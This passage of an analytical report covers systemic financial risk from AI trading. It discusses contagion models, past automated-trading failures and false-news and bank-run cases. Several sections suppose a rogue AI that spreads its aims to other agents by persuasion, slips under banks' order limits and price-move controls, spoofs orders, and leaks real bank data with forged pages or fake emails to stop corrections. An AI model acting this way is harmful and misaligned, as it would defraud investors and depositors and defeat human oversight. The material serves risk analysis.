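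Nagaraj and Lee also study faults that pass from agent to agent, for example through shared passwords or software. The outcome depends on the branching ratio, the average number of other agents to which each affected agent passes the fault. Below 1, the fault dies out after reaching a few agents. Above 1, it can reach a share S of the whole group, where

S = 1 − e^(−branching ratio × S)

An outbreak that takes hold reaches 31 per cent of agents at a branching ratio of 1.2 and about 80 per cent at a ratio of 2. At the higher ratio, dividing the agents into four isolated groups would limit an outbreak that starts in one group to about 20 per cent of all agents, but an attacker who could start one in every group could still reach about 80 per cent.

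A rogue agent might also spread its aims by persuasion, without breaking into anything. It could send other agents requests that look authorised, which they would carry out with their own permissions. In one of Nagaraj and Lee's examples, technical faults contribute 0.8 to the branching ratio and persuasion adds 0.4, bringing the total to 1.2. A firm that checked only its technical security would see only the 0.8 and think it was safe. Adding the two numbers assumes that a persuaded agent goes on to spread the fault by both routes.

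Nagaraj and Lee chose all the parameters in these results to illustrate how the mathematics behaves, and they present the figures as "existence proofs of structure, not as forecasts." The harm is also an abstract quantity, not one derived from prices or an order book. The two results show how an error could reach many firms, but explaining the effects of those firms' trades would still require a theory of markets.

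### Seeing the market in the same way

AI systems might also look different from each other until a crisis comes. In an April draft, *Representation Homogeneity and Systemic Instability in AI-Dominated Financial Markets*, Qiu and Han (2026) make this argument about representations, the features an AI extracts from raw data before it makes a forecast. Two systems could weigh those features differently and usually make different price forecasts. But if neither has a feature for some warning sign, such as a slow decline in the number of buyers, both will miss it.

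The model has one asset, a market maker and a group of AI traders. The market maker's prices become more sensitive to orders as it takes on a larger position. The traders' representations drift towards a common industry standard, but the traders still differ in their attitudes to risk and how fast they learn. Because they tend to expect the same thing, prices move smoothly and measured volatility falls. Low volatility makes larger positions look safe, so borrowing builds up unnoticed. When a shock arrives, volatility jumps and the traders all cut their positions at once.

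The trading rule in the model shows why different attitudes to risk don't prevent this. Leaving out trading costs and leverage limits, each trader's position is

position = forecast return ÷ (risk aversion × volatility²)

If volatility doubles and the forecast stays the same, cautious and bold funds both sell three-quarters of their positions, even though those positions differ in size. Trading costs would slow the selling and make it less uniform. The result also depends on Qiu and Han's assumption that every trader uses the same estimate of volatility, which may not be true of real firms.

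Qiu and Han then propose that disagreement keeps buying and selling roughly in balance until the average distance between representations falls below a threshold, at which point synchronised trading reinforces itself and the risk of a crash rises sharply. They expect the threshold to be greater than zero, so the danger would begin before the systems became identical. The threshold is still a hypothesis. The draft includes a detailed plan for simulations to look for it but no results from them, although the conclusion refers to the threshold as if it had been found. Qiu and Han acknowledge that today's markets mix many kinds of trader, and they treat a market full of near-identical systems as an extreme case for stress tests.

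### Do different instructions make the systems different enough?

One objection is that firms use the same model in different ways, because they write different prompts, connect different data, and have different mandates and risk limits. A pension fund that must hold bonds for 30 years and a hedge fund that can sell the same day might get the same analysis and make opposite trades.

Kohli's work gives a way to estimate how much this helps. Suppose one provider supplies about 80 per cent of the agents, and 40 per cent of the variation in agents' views comes from their clients' own circumstances. However many agents there are, their views are only as diverse as those of about two independent investors. Spreading the agents over a very large number of providers would raise that figure only to 3.5. More individual advice would help more. If clients' circumstances accounted for 90 per cent of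 the variation, the same formula would give about 12 independent investors, even with the dominant provider. But Kohli assumed the 40 per cent figure rather than measuring it, so this reply could be mostly right or mostly wrong.

Market-wide selling did not increase in Kohli's simulation even when the agents held very similar opinions. An agent that rates one share poorly usually buys another, so shared opinions led to crowding in particular shares and had little effect on the whole index. Market-wide selling came from the automatic rules for cutting risk. Three measures together reduced extreme selling by 63 per cent: varying the settings of those rules, spreading trades over several days and capping the agents' share of trading. Using more providers made almost no difference.

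Nagaraj and Lee, by contrast, want to limit many firms' dependence on one model. The disagreement is mostly about what kind of error to expect. If an error makes every agent prefer banks to oil companies, its effects will largely cancel out across the index, as Kohli found. The common shock in Nagaraj and Lee's theory is closer to an error that makes every agent sell everything, which will not cancel out. A rogue AI trying to cause a panic would presumably try to induce this kind of error.

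Nagaraj and Lee also argue that agents could share risk even if every one runs a different model, because each may partly copy the average behaviour of the others. If an agent passes on a fraction λ of that average, the harm from its own errors is multiplied by 1 ÷ (1 − λ). In their example, λ is 0.1 in calm conditions and 0.6 under stress, so harm per agent rises from 0.167 to 0.375. This happens to all the agents at the same time, and using more varied models does not prevent it.

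They call the rise in copying under stress a conjecture. In the laboratory evidence they cite, language models without special instructions herded less than finance professionals, which is mildly reassuring, but nobody had tested whether that changes under stress.

Firms' different mandates and data probably make a general collapse less likely than the simplest monoculture argument suggests. Risk limits are a less convincing source of diversity, because they often force a firm to sell, and two firms with different limits may still reach them on the same afternoon.

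### What theory can show without calibration

Adding more agents will not average out an error they all share, and a system that looks safe on its own may be dangerous alongside a thousand copies. Both conclusions follow mathematically if the theory's assumptions hold. Measurement is needed to establish how often they hold and how much money would be at stake.

The results depend heavily on numbers that nobody has. If Nagaraj and Lee's common shock occurred in 0.3 per cent of periods instead of 3 per cent, the harm in the worst periods would fall from 0.75 to 0.21 units per agent. Raising the branching ratio from 0.8 to 1.2 can increase the number of affected agents from a few to nearly a third of the total. A supervisor could hardly use past incidents to tell these cases apart because, as Nagaraj and Lee point out, there may have been one event that hit a whole group of agents, or none.

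Researchers have only begun to calibrate these models, which means setting their parameters from real data. Kohli used 33 years of share returns and measured market shares for AI providers, but had to assume how much of the market the agents would manage. Kohli also built a fragility index that explained 56 per cent of the variation in extreme selling across 80 simulated economies that were not used to fit it. That is a respectable forecast, but Kohli's own model generated the economies, so the test could not show whether real markets behave differently.

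Agents may sell together because they share a flaw, because a fault has spread between them, or because they are copying each other. Total losses look much the same in all three cases, so more data on them would not show which mechanism is at work. Nagaraj and Lee suggest an experiment that researchers could run now. It would repeat the laboratory tests of herding with less time to decide, or with conflicting information, to see whether the AI systems copy each other more.

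## Past failures of automated trading

Regulators have investigated three cases in which automated trading went badly wrong within minutes, and their reports provide real figures to compare with the theory. The systems followed fixed rules and were not AI in the modern sense, let alone rogue AI. The failures came from a badly chosen instruction, a faulty software installation and a number typed into the wrong box.

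### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

At 2:32 p.m. in New York on May 6, 2010, a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-minis, futures contracts on the S&P 500 index of large US companies. The contracts were worth about $4.1 billion, and the company was selling them to offset possible losses on shares it owned. The official account is the *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* (2010) by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the US regulators of shares and futures. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes it at length.

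The company used an algorithm to sell futures at 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of the price or how quickly the sale went. The algorithm had access to market volume but no secret information. It sold faster when trading was heavier, based on the assumption that high volume meant the market could absorb more sales. But volume also rises when frightened traders pass the same contracts back and forth.

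It sold about 35,000 contracts, worth $1.9 billion, in 13 minutes. Fast trading firms and longer-term investors bought many of them at first, as did arbitrageurs, who profit from price gaps between markets. The arbitrageurs bought the cheap futures and sold the matching shares, which carried the fall from the futures market into the stock market. By 2:45:28 p.m., offers to buy E-minis had dropped below 1,050 contracts, less than 1 per cent of the level at the start of the day.

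At that moment an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange paused E-mini trading for five seconds, during which traders could still enter, change or cancel orders. When trading resumed, the price steadied and soon began to rise. CME Group (2010), which owns the exchange, credits the pause with giving buyers time to return. CME has an interest in crediting its own safeguard, but the timing supports its explanation.

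The pause covered only the futures, and many individual shares kept falling. Small investors' stop-loss orders were still arriving, and there were few buyers. Between 2:40 and 3:00 p.m., more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60 per cent away from their 2:40 levels. Some sellers received a cent a share, because the only bids left were placeholders that market makers had never expected anyone to accept. The exchanges later cancelled these extreme trades. By 3:08 p.m. most prices were close to where they had started. At its lowest, the Dow Jones Industrial Average, another index of US shares, had been down about 1,000 points, or 9 per cent.

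The size of the sale explains only a small part of the fall. In a statement quoted by the blog Misunderstood Finance (2010), CME pointed out that 75,000 contracts were only 1.3 per cent of the 5.7 million traded that day. If daily volatility was 2 per cent, the square-root rule predicts that such a sale would lower the price by about 0.2 per cent. The rest of the fall must have come from the way the algorithm sold, other people's selling and the disappearance of buyers.

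Kirilenko and colleagues used records from more than 15,000 accounts to study the fastest traders. They identified 16 high-frequency traders, accounts that had bought and sold constantly over the previous three days while holding very little at any time. On 6 May these traders kept to their usual pattern and never held more than about 4,000 contracts, so they could not have absorbed a sale of 75,000. Shortly before the pause they quickly sold about 2,000 contracts they had bought earlier, and the price dropped sharply again. Slower market makers kept what they had bought until after the pause, but they never held more than 1,500 contracts between them.

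The high-frequency traders seem to have made the last part of the fall worse just by trading as they did every day. A firm that watched its own algorithms for unusual behaviour would probably have found none.

### Disputed causes of the flash crash

In April 2015 the CFTC charged a British futures trader, Navinder Singh Sarao, with spoofing. A spoofer misleads other traders about supply and demand by placing orders he intends to cancel. In the small order book described earlier, a spoofer might offer 5,000 shares at $10.05 without wanting to sell any. Other traders would see a large seller waiting and lower the prices they were willing to pay.

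Sarao's software placed four to six very large sell orders a few price levels above the best asking price and moved them whenever the market moved, so that they were rarely filled. The CFTC's *Federal Court in Chicago Orders U.K. Resident Navinder Singh Sarao to Pay* (2016) reports that he admitted running it for more than four hours on the day of the 2010 flash crash. His orders made up 20 to 29 per cent of all the offers to sell in the E-mini order book, and a court found that they had contributed to an extreme imbalance between buy and sell orders. He agreed to pay more than $38 million and pleaded guilty to spoofing and wire fraud. A judge later sentenced him to a year of home detention rather than prison because he had helped the government identify other cheats, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Trader blamed for 2010 ‘flash crash’ gets no jail for spoofing* (2020).

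Sarao's admissions leave open whether the crash would have happened without him. He cancelled his orders at 2:40 p.m. New York time, about five minutes before the pause, and the price kept falling afterwards. The orders were worth about $200 million, compared with $4.1 billion for the mutual fund company's sale. Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016), in *The Flash Crash*, examined the trading in detail and blamed the large sale and market conditions together. They thought it "highly unlikely" that Sarao's orders could have caused the crash, according to FindKnowDo's *Academics Deconstruct the Flash Crash of 2010*.

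CME disputed the official emphasis on the sale, which it described as legitimate hedging in an already falling market. Menkveld and Yueshen, in another paper called *The Flash Crash*, suggest that arbitrage between markets broke down. If so, the seller could sell only to buyers in the futures market, though buyers elsewhere might have paid more.

These explanations are partly compatible. The large sale was probably the main trigger, the thin market made it dangerous, and Sarao was at most a minor contributor. His method still matters because it needs much less money than selling, and a rogue AI that could place orders might use it to mislead other traders. On the day of the crash, his layering program changed its orders more than 81,000 times but traded only 81 contracts, worth about $4.4 million.

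### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

The broker Knight Capital handled about 10 per cent of trading in US-listed shares. The SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013) describes how Knight lost more than $460 million because a technician missed one server.

Knight was updating SMARS, the system that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. The new code was supposed to replace Power Peg, an old function that Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted, and it reused the signal that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician copied the new code to seven of the eight servers, and nobody checked the work. When customers' orders reached the eighth server on 1 August, the signal started Power Peg.

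Power Peg originally counted the shares it bought or sold and stopped when an order was complete. Knight moved that counter to another part of the software in 2005 and did not test Power Peg again. The eighth server therefore kept sending orders even though the exchanges had already filled them. Another part of Knight's system detected that the orders had been filled but did not send the server that information, which would have made it stop.

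SMARS turned 212 small customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks in about 45 minutes. Knight was left with $3.5 billion of shares it did not want, and it owed $3.15 billion of other shares that it had sold without owning them. Prices moved by more than 5 per cent in 75 of the stocks, and by more than 10 per cent in 37 of those. Knight accounted for over half the trading in those 37 stocks. Its purchases and sales were almost equal in value, so they would have largely cancelled out in a broad index.

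Knight's staff had several chances to stop the error sooner. An internal system sent 97 e-mails mentioning Power Peg before the market opened, but staff did not usually read such messages. The account that collected the unwanted shares had a $2 million limit, but no software enforced it. Senior staff saw the account filling up, but their screen did not show the limit and lagged when trading was heavy. Engineers then removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which started Power Peg on those as well.

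Knight eventually stopped the orders itself. It had no written procedure for when to disconnect a malfunctioning system, so its engineers tried to diagnose the fault while the system continued to trade. A kill switch, which cancels a system's orders and blocks new ones, would have limited the loss if someone had used it in the first few minutes.

The financial damage was permanent. Knight ran short of the capital that regulators require, and its parent company merged with another trading firm, GETCO, the following year. Knight also paid a $12 million penalty in the first case under a rule requiring brokers to control their access to markets (SEC, 2013). The SEC had adopted the rule six months after the flash crash. Knight's compliance department had concluded that the firm met it, but had not considered in its review what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned.

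### Citigroup, 2 May 2022

On a public holiday in the UK, a Citigroup trader in London wanted to sell $58 million of European shares. The trader typed 58 million into the box for the number of index units instead of the box for their value. According to the UK Financial Conduct Authority's *Final Notice* (2024), this created a basket of 349 stock orders worth $444 billion.

The trader checked the value of the basket, but a data feed was down and the software used a price of −1 for each unit. The screen therefore showed −58,000,000, which looked right for a sale of $58 million. The software then displayed 711 warnings in one window, with only the first 18 visible without scrolling. The trader overrode every warning that could be overridden and clicked through a final confirmation showing a total of about $196 billion.

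Citigroup's controls stopped most of the basket, in several stages.

| What happened to the basket | Stock orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked by limits that the trader could not override | 58 | $248 billion |
| Rejected by the trading system for missing data or closed markets | 7 | $7 billion |
| Suspended after starting to trade | 242 | $163 billion |
| Still active when the trader cancelled | 42 | $24.6 billion |
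| Sold | Parts of 283 | $1.4 billion |

The algorithm that carried out the trades had access to market data and could send orders to exchanges in 13 countries. It could not detect that the basket was absurd, but it was designed to spread the sales over the rest of the day, so it sent only a small part of each order to the market at a time. This did far less harm than selling everything at once would have done.

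Even so, an index of large European companies outside the UK fell just over 4 per cent below its previous close within five minutes. The FCA says only that the fall "coincided" with the sales, but the timing makes another cause unlikely. The drop lasted a few minutes, but the orders ran for about 14 minutes. Trading suspensions and other investors' purchases therefore seem to have ended the drop before the trader cancelled the basket at 9:10 a.m.

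The trader noticed the mistake before either of the teams responsible for spotting it, after seeing an unexpected and rapidly growing position on a risk screen. One team was covering for absent colleagues and did not act on 284 alerts about large orders. While the market was falling, its members telephoned other trading desks and searched the news for an explanation. A second team e-mailed the first team 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the orders, then followed up four hours later.

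Citigroup's New York desk had set a limit in 2013 on the total value of a basket, but the London desk had none. Early in the Covid pandemic, the bank had also raised the price move needed to suspend an order from 5 to 15 per cent, and it had not reviewed that threshold for two years. The *Final Notice* (2024) from the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) adds that Citigroup tested its systems one at a time, but not how an order would travel through all of them. The PRA had repeatedly warned the bank about its trading controls. Citigroup lost $48 million on the trades and paid the two regulators £61.6 million in fines.

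This case weakens the earlier conclusion that one seller is very unlikely to move a whole market in calm conditions. The square-root rule suggested that a 5 per cent fall in an index future would take about $156 billion of sales, even under stress, whereas Citigroup sold $1.4 billion. The markets are different, and trading was thin because of the holiday, but the gap is too large for these differences to explain fully. The rule is a poor guide to sudden sales, and a plunge of a few minutes may take far less selling than a lasting fall.

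### Comparing the cases

| | Flash crash, 2010 | Knight Capital, 2012 | Citigroup, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | 36 minutes from the start of the sale to near-full recovery | About 45 minutes | About 14 minutes |
| Peak move | About 9% in the Dow; 60% or more in some securities | More than 10% in 37 stocks | Just over 4% in a European index |
| Recovery | Nearly complete by 3:08 p.m. | The SEC describes price effects only while the orders lasted | Within minutes |
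| Cause | A large sale that ignored price, in a thin market; accounts differ | Old code on one server | A number in the wrong box |
| What stopped it | A five-second pause, then returning buyers | Knight's staff | Suspended orders and buyers, then the trader |
| Lasting damage | Losses for some investors, after exchanges cancelled the most extreme trades | A loss of more than $460 million and a merger | A $48 million loss and £61.6 million in fines |

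No official or scholarly inquiry appears to have shown that AI-driven trading amplified a particular market move between 2024 and 2026. This is only mildly reassuring, because investigations are slow. The SEC took 14 months to publish its findings on Knight, and the UK regulators took two years over Citigroup. The CFTC charged Sarao almost five years after the flash crash. AI trading might also be hard to identify. Kirilenko and colleagues had to infer which traders were high-frequency from how they traded, because the exchange records did not label them.

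The three cases are good evidence that automated systems can disrupt markets faster than people can understand what is happening, even when nobody intends it. Knight was mainly a costly accident at one firm, although it also disrupted trading in dozens of stocks. The flash crash and the Citigroup error disrupted whole markets. None of the three became a financial crisis, because the falls ended before lenders had much time to make margin calls and gave people little reason to doubt that banks could repay their debts. Knight's losses were large, but its shareholders and new investors could absorb them.

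Luck may have limited the damage, because the flash crash ended almost an hour before the US stock market closed. If prices had plunged at 3:58 p.m., many funds and lenders would have had to value their holdings at the lowest prices, and some would have demanded cash overnight. Exchanges could still have cancelled the worst trades, but many investors would have spent the evening wondering what was wrong.

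### Why an adaptive system might do more damage

The faulty systems of 2010, 2012 and 2022 did not try to get around the safeguards. When Citigroup's controls blocked a $2 billion order, the software did not split it into smaller orders and resubmit them. The mutual fund company's algorithm did not time its sales to keep prices falling after the five-second pause. Safeguards that stop a mistake may work less well against a system that learns where the limits are.

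Within two weeks of the error, Citigroup had limited each basket in London to $4 billion and each stock order within it to $250 million. These limits would have stopped the $444 billion mistake. But the sales that reached the market came to $1.4 billion, an average of about $4 million for each of the 349 stocks in the original basket. A system that deliberately entered a $1.4 billion basket like this would be well within both limits. The FCA says a basket limit also reduces some of the risk of deliberate abuse, but it does much less to prevent abuse through orders of this size than through enormous ones.

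Citigroup also restored the control that suspends trading in a stock after its price moves 5 per cent. If an AI system had information about this control, it could stop selling a stock after a 4 per cent move and sell something else. Citigroup's trader happened to make the mistake on a public holiday, when many traders are away, but an AI system could choose such a day deliberately.

An adaptive system would still need other people to keep selling. In 2010 and 2022, buyers returned within minutes, once they saw that prices had fallen for no good reason, and evading a firm's limits would not stop them from returning. Sarao's software adapted to the market by moving its orders to avoid trades, and the court found that he tried to manipulate E-mini prices tens of thousands of times between April 2010 and April 2015. He evaded punishment for years and hurt the people who traded against him, but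 a flash crash occurred on only one of the days when he tried to manipulate prices.

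## Past panics caused by false news, stolen data and rapid withdrawals

Limits on an AI's trading account will not stop it from publishing a false report. False reports have moved markets several times since 2013, but in the best-known cases prices recovered soon after someone with authority denied the report. The 2023 run on Silicon Valley Bank, which was driven by true news, did far more damage.

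### False reports that moved prices

On 23 April 2013 hackers took over the Twitter account of the Associated Press (AP), a news agency, and falsely reported that two explosions at the White House had injured President Obama. The message went out at 1:07 p.m. New York time, KQED reported. Over the next few minutes the Dow fell by 0.98 per cent and the S&P 500 lost $136.5 billion, according to Reuters data in Business Insurance's *Hackers seize AP Twitter feed, send market moving bogus message*. Oil prices and US government bond yields also dipped. The Associated Press (2013) denied the report at 1:12 p.m., and prices quickly recovered. Traders who subscribed to the agency's newswire could have been suspicious even sooner, because the message never appeared there, according to DW's *Hoax AP tweet causes panic*.

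A fake photograph of an explosion near the Pentagon had a smaller effect on 22 May 2023. The S&P 500 fell by about 0.3 per cent, according to the Los Angeles Times' *How a fake AI photo of a Pentagon blast went viral* (2023), which called the photograph possibly the first AI-generated image to move the market. According to PolitiFact, local authorities debunked the report within 20 minutes, and the building in the picture was not the Pentagon. The New Arab reports that the market reaction lasted a few minutes.

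On 9 January 2024 hackers used the SEC's own X account to announce falsely that it had approved exchange-traded funds that hold bitcoin. One of them had taken over a phone number linked to the account to receive its password reset codes. The price of bitcoin rose by more than $1,000, then fell by more than $2,000 after the SEC corrected the post, according to the U.S. Department of Justice. Bitcoin was trading at roughly $46,000, so it moved by about 2 and then 4 per cent. The post stayed up for 25 minutes, and the SEC's chair, Gary Gensler, denied it from his personal account, according to Fortune's *The SEC’s X account got hacked by a 25-year-old* (2024).

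The largest move probably came from an honest mistake. On 7 April 2025, US shares were falling because of President Trump's new tariffs when a false report appeared on X that he was considering a 90-day pause for every country except China. Someone had apparently misunderstood a television interview with Kevin Hassett, one of his economic advisers. The S&P 500 rose by more than 7 per cent, then lost nearly all of the gain when the White House called the report fake (Roberts, *False report of Trump considering a 90-day tariff pause*, 2025). The confusion lasted less than half an hour (Associated Press, *Bogus report on tariff pause briefly lifted markets*, 2025). Axios' *Markets lurch on false Trump tariff pause report* (2025) describes the swing as having little precedent in market history.

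The rise in prices also helped spread the report that had caused it. Trading software reacted to the headline first, according to an NBC News story shared by Axios. The television channel CNBC then put the claim on screen at about 10:14 a.m. while trying to explain why the market was soaring. The news agency Reuters published and later withdrew a story based on CNBC's headline, according to statements quoted by Poynter.

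Moving the market with false news is far cheaper than selling billions of dollars of futures. One mistaken headline moved the whole index and cost its author nothing.

But the false tariff report raised the index, at a time when investors were desperate for good news. The two false reports of attacks lowered share indexes by 1 per cent or less. The bitcoin and tariff reports matched what many investors already hoped for, and both were close to the truth. The SEC approved the bitcoin funds the next day, and Trump announced a 90-day pause for most countries two days after the false headline. Four cases are too few to establish a rule, but a false report probably moves prices most when people already half expect it.

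All four claims were easy to disprove. Reporters work inside the White House, and the SEC knows what it has approved. Some people lost money by trading at the wrong moment, but none of these disruptions came close to a financial crisis.

### Thefts of unpublished results

Thieves who gained live access to sensitive data have tended to keep their access secret. In August 2015 the SEC charged 32 defendants over the theft of more than 100,000 corporate press releases from newswires, the services that companies use to publish their results. Hackers copied the releases before publication and passed them to traders, who made more than $100 million over about five years. In one example from the SEC's complaint, a newswire held a company's profit warning for 36 minutes before releasing it. The traders started betting against the company's shares ten minutes after the newswire received the warning,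 and made $511,000 when the price fell.

In charges brought in January 2019, the SEC alleged that one of the same hackers later broke into EDGAR, its system for company filings. Traders used the stolen files to buy and sell ahead of at least 157 earnings announcements between May and October 2016. They made at least $4.1 million, an average of about $26,000 per announcement.

These thieves needed prices to hold steady while they traded, and publishing a stolen profit warning would have lowered the price before they finished selling. The information was also true and about to become public, so their trades mostly changed who profited from a price move that was already coming. Data theft alone therefore did not cause panic, and it seems unlikely to do so when the thief wants to profit from ordinary company news.

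A rogue AI could try to cause disorder by publishing what it found. One manufacturer's quarterly results would probably cause little panic, but news of a bank's funding problems could cause more.

### The run on Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) was a Californian bank with many customers in the technology industry. On 8 March 2023 it announced that it had sold $21 billion of securities at a loss of $1.8 billion and needed to raise new capital. Depositors withdrew $42 billion in 24 hours, according to Cyprus Mail's *AI-generated content raises risks of more bank runs, UK study shows* (2025). The Federal Reserve's review of the failure says the bank expected depositors to withdraw about $100 billion more on 10 March, but regulators closed it that morning. SVB had about $173 billion of deposits before the run, so it lost 24 per cent of them in a day and would have lost about 82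 per cent in two days.

A denial could not have stopped this run the way AP's denial stopped the fall in 2013, because the bank's losses were real. A sharp rise in interest rates had reduced the value of SVB's older, low-interest bonds. SVB could have held those bonds until they repaid in full, but only if its depositors had left their money in the bank.

*Social Contagion and Bank Runs* (Rajan and Ruaño, 2026) calculates how much of its deposits SVB could have repaid by selling its assets. SVB had $13 billion of assets that it could easily turn into cash and $174 billion of long-term assets. Selling the long-term assets at a 15 per cent discount would raise $148 billion, which together with the $13 billion would cover 93 cents of each dollar of deposits. At any discount above 8 per cent, SVB could not repay all deposits in full.

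Like the investment firms described earlier, depositors therefore had to choose whether to run or stay, but they had even less reason to wait. Suppose a company keeps $1 million at a bank, and deposit insurance covers the first $250,000. If the bank fails and depositors recover 90 per cent of their uninsured money, the company loses $75,000. If moving the money costs $100 of a manager's time, the company should move it once the chance of failure exceeds 1 in 750. A denial has to be extremely convincing to bring the company's estimate of the risk below that level.

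In the share market, traders who doubt a false rumour can profit by buying while prices are down, as those who bought during the AP hoax did within minutes. Few people would profit by depositing money in a bank that others think is about to fail, so a bank run has no equivalent of the value traders who stop a fall in share prices. Withdrawals also tend not to reverse, because a company that has safely moved its money has little reason to move it back.

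About 94 per cent of SVB's deposits were above the insurance limit. On 12 March the US government promised to protect all of them, which ended the danger for SVB's customers but not for other banks. Rajan and Ruaño cite research that used payments data to identify run-like withdrawals at 22 banks that month. A few large depositors drove these withdrawals, mostly at banks with weak finances. First Republic, another Californian bank, received $30 billion of deposits from a group of banks but still failed on 1 May.

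Social media probably made the run on SVB faster. *Social Media as a Bank Run Catalyst* (Cookson, Fox and colleagues, 2023) links discussion on Twitter to the distress at SVB and other regional banks. Online banking itself may matter less than people assume. A 2025 European Central Bank working paper on large banks that the ECB supervises found that greater use of online banking made extreme deposit outflows only slightly worse.

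### Can a rumour empty a sound bank?

Iyer and Puri, in *Understanding Bank Runs*, studied minute-by-minute withdrawals from an Indian bank whose depositors ran in 2001 after a different bank failed. The bank they studied had no loans to the failed one, and it survived. Deposit insurance only partly prevented withdrawals. Depositors were more likely to run if others in their social network did, and less likely if they had a longer relationship with the bank. This is good evidence that a bank can suffer a run without having done anything wrong, though these depositors were reacting to a real failure nearby.

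A public campaign had much less effect in Catalonia in October 2017. After Sabadell and CaixaBank decided to move their headquarters out of the region, independence activists called for coordinated withdrawals, including through a Twitter account that later had 357,000 followers. Sabadell's deposits fell by 1.8 per cent over the month, from €100.5 billion to €98.7 billion, while CaixaBank's rose slightly, according to GlobalCapital's *Can Twitter predict a bank run?*. A large audience was not enough to cause a run, although protest is a weaker motive for withdrawing money than fear of losing it.

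### Experiments with rumours

In the most widely reported test of AI-written bank rumours, from February 2025, the research company Say No to Disinfo and the communications firm Fenimore Harper used AI to create headlines, websites and social media posts suggesting that money in British banks was not safe. They surveyed 500 UK residents who had seen such material. Tech Monitor reports that 33.6 per cent said they were extremely likely to move their money and another 27.2 per cent said somewhat likely. Roughly 80 per cent said they were likely to share the material, according to ABA Banking Journal (2025).

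The researchers estimated that each £10 spent on targeted advertising could move up to £1 million of deposits. At that rate, someone could remove £5 billion from a bank for £50,000. But they also projected that at least 405 people would act for every 1,000 advertisements, an extraordinarily high response rate for online advertising. If only one person acted for every 1,000 advertisements, each £10 would move about £2,500. Removing £5 billion would then cost around £20 million, and the attacker would run out of people to persuade. The survey also measured only what people said they would do just after seeing alarming stories. In practice, many of them would probably have checked the news or done nothing.

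Another survey, *Bank Run, Interrupted*, published in Management Science, tested how a bank might answer a rumour. In March 2025, it asked 1,200 Americans to imagine a run on another bank in their state. They all read a viral post urging people to withdraw their money and were told that some of their own deposits were uninsured. The online appendix describes eight randomly assigned versions. In one, a friend had already withdrawn money. In others, the bank sent a reassuring email or text, or a news article quoted the president or the head of the Federal Reserve. One group saw a weather headline instead.

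The study then used an AI model to play depositors, checked its answers against the human ones, and tested many more messages. Direct, personal messages from the bank with strong reassurance substantially reduced the number who intended to withdraw. The human participants reasoned very differently about the same post. One who chose to withdraw wrote that "rumors become reality when enough people panic", while another said that a single post about a different bank did not justify panic. Both have a point, and the first comment describes fairly well what happened at SVB.

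Rajan and Ruaño simulated the spread of a run between banks with 50 depositors each. In their main simulation, an OpenAI language model decided whether each depositor would withdraw. About 81 per cent of uninsured depositors withdrew, as did 35 per cent of insured ones, who had much less to lose. They also varied the links between simulated versions of SVB and First Republic, repeating the simulation 20 times for each setting.

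| Links in the simulation | Runs in which First Republic failed |
|---|---|
| Depositors read each other's posts within each bank | 1 of 20 |
| Some depositors connect the two banks | 4 of 20 |
| Both of these | 13 of 20 |
| Both, and news of trouble at SVB spreads to First Republic | 17 of 20 |

The links were far more dangerous together than separately. But the researchers scripted SVB's decline, so the simulation shows how panic might spread from a bank in real trouble, not that a false rumour could start the panic.

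All this evidence is indirect. The OECD's *AI-Driven Fake News Could Trigger Bank Runs, UK Study Warns* (2025) classified the threat as a hazard because no AI-driven bank run had occurred.

### What live data would add

An AI with live access to a bank's data could wait for a bad day to spread rumours, then check whether they were working. Hourly withdrawals would show which messages had frightened people, so it could write more like those and drop the rest. Lawfare argues that people who attack a company's reputation already watch responses and adjust their tactics in real time. They usually have to rely on public reactions, which are a poor guide to whether money is moving.

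Customer records would make targeting much more effective. A rumour on social media mostly reaches people whose deposits are fully insured. An AI that knew every balance could instead write to the finance managers of the thousand largest uninsured depositors, quoting each company's exact balance. If each company held $20 million, together they could withdraw $20 billion. This would resemble the runs of March 2023, in which a few large depositors withdrew most of the money. The public might not hear about the run until after the withdrawals.

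The volume of false news seems less important. An AI could publish thousands of articles, images and posts, far more than a bank could answer one by one, but so many fakes may also send people back to sources they trust. *GenAI Misinformation, Trust, and News Consumption*, by Campante, Durante and colleagues, describes a field experiment that raised concern about misinformation among readers of a German newspaper. Their trust in news fell, including in that newspaper, yet their daily visits to its digital content rose by 2.5 per cent. People might also turn to a central bank's statement when fakes are common.

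The most dangerous use of stolen data is probably to mix it with lies. For example, an AI could leak a bank's genuine internal report of a £300 million loss, with one forged page that puts the loss at £3 billion. Journalists could confirm that most of the document was real, and the bank could not honestly issue the quick, complete denial that worked in 2013 and 2025. To correct the forged page, it would have to announce a loss it had not planned to reveal.

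An AI with the bank's credentials could also interfere with the correction. It might email customers from the bank's real address to say that withdrawals would stop at noon. Once customers learned that one such message was fake, they would have good reason to distrust later ones, including the personal reassurance that worked best in the survey. No experiment seems to have tested either this or a mixture of true and forged documents on people with real money at stake.

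### When an error becomes a run

A false report is most likely to start a run if depositors could lose money by waiting and nobody can quickly prove that the bank is safe. Insurance reduces the fear of losing money, though insured people sometimes run too. Proving that a bank is safe is harder, because its safety depends partly on how many people believe in it. Public mood probably matters too. In December 2026, after warnings about AI-enabled cyberattacks on banks, The Straits Times' *Does the AI panic mean it's time to stash cash* (2026) described a "prepper" mentality spreading to personal finance. Customers' AI agents might also give a bank less time to respond, as a Federal Reserve governor warned in EconoTimes' *Fed Warns AI Agents Could Speed Bank Runs* (2026).

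Whether the rumour can come true then depends on how much cash the bank has. SVB's liquid assets were only about 7.5 per cent of its deposits. Once withdrawals exceeded that, it had to borrow or sell long-term assets at a loss, and every loss gave the remaining depositors a better reason to leave. A bank in that position can borrow from the central bank against its bonds, but SVB had not prepared to do so quickly. A bank with enough cash or a loan already arranged could pay everyone who asked until the rumour died down.

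## Experiments with AI traders in simulated markets

In a simulated market, researchers can repeat the same crash hundreds of times and change one detail at a time. Their experiments with AI traders have produced the best evidence against the herding argument and some of the best evidence for it.

### Do AI traders follow the crowd?

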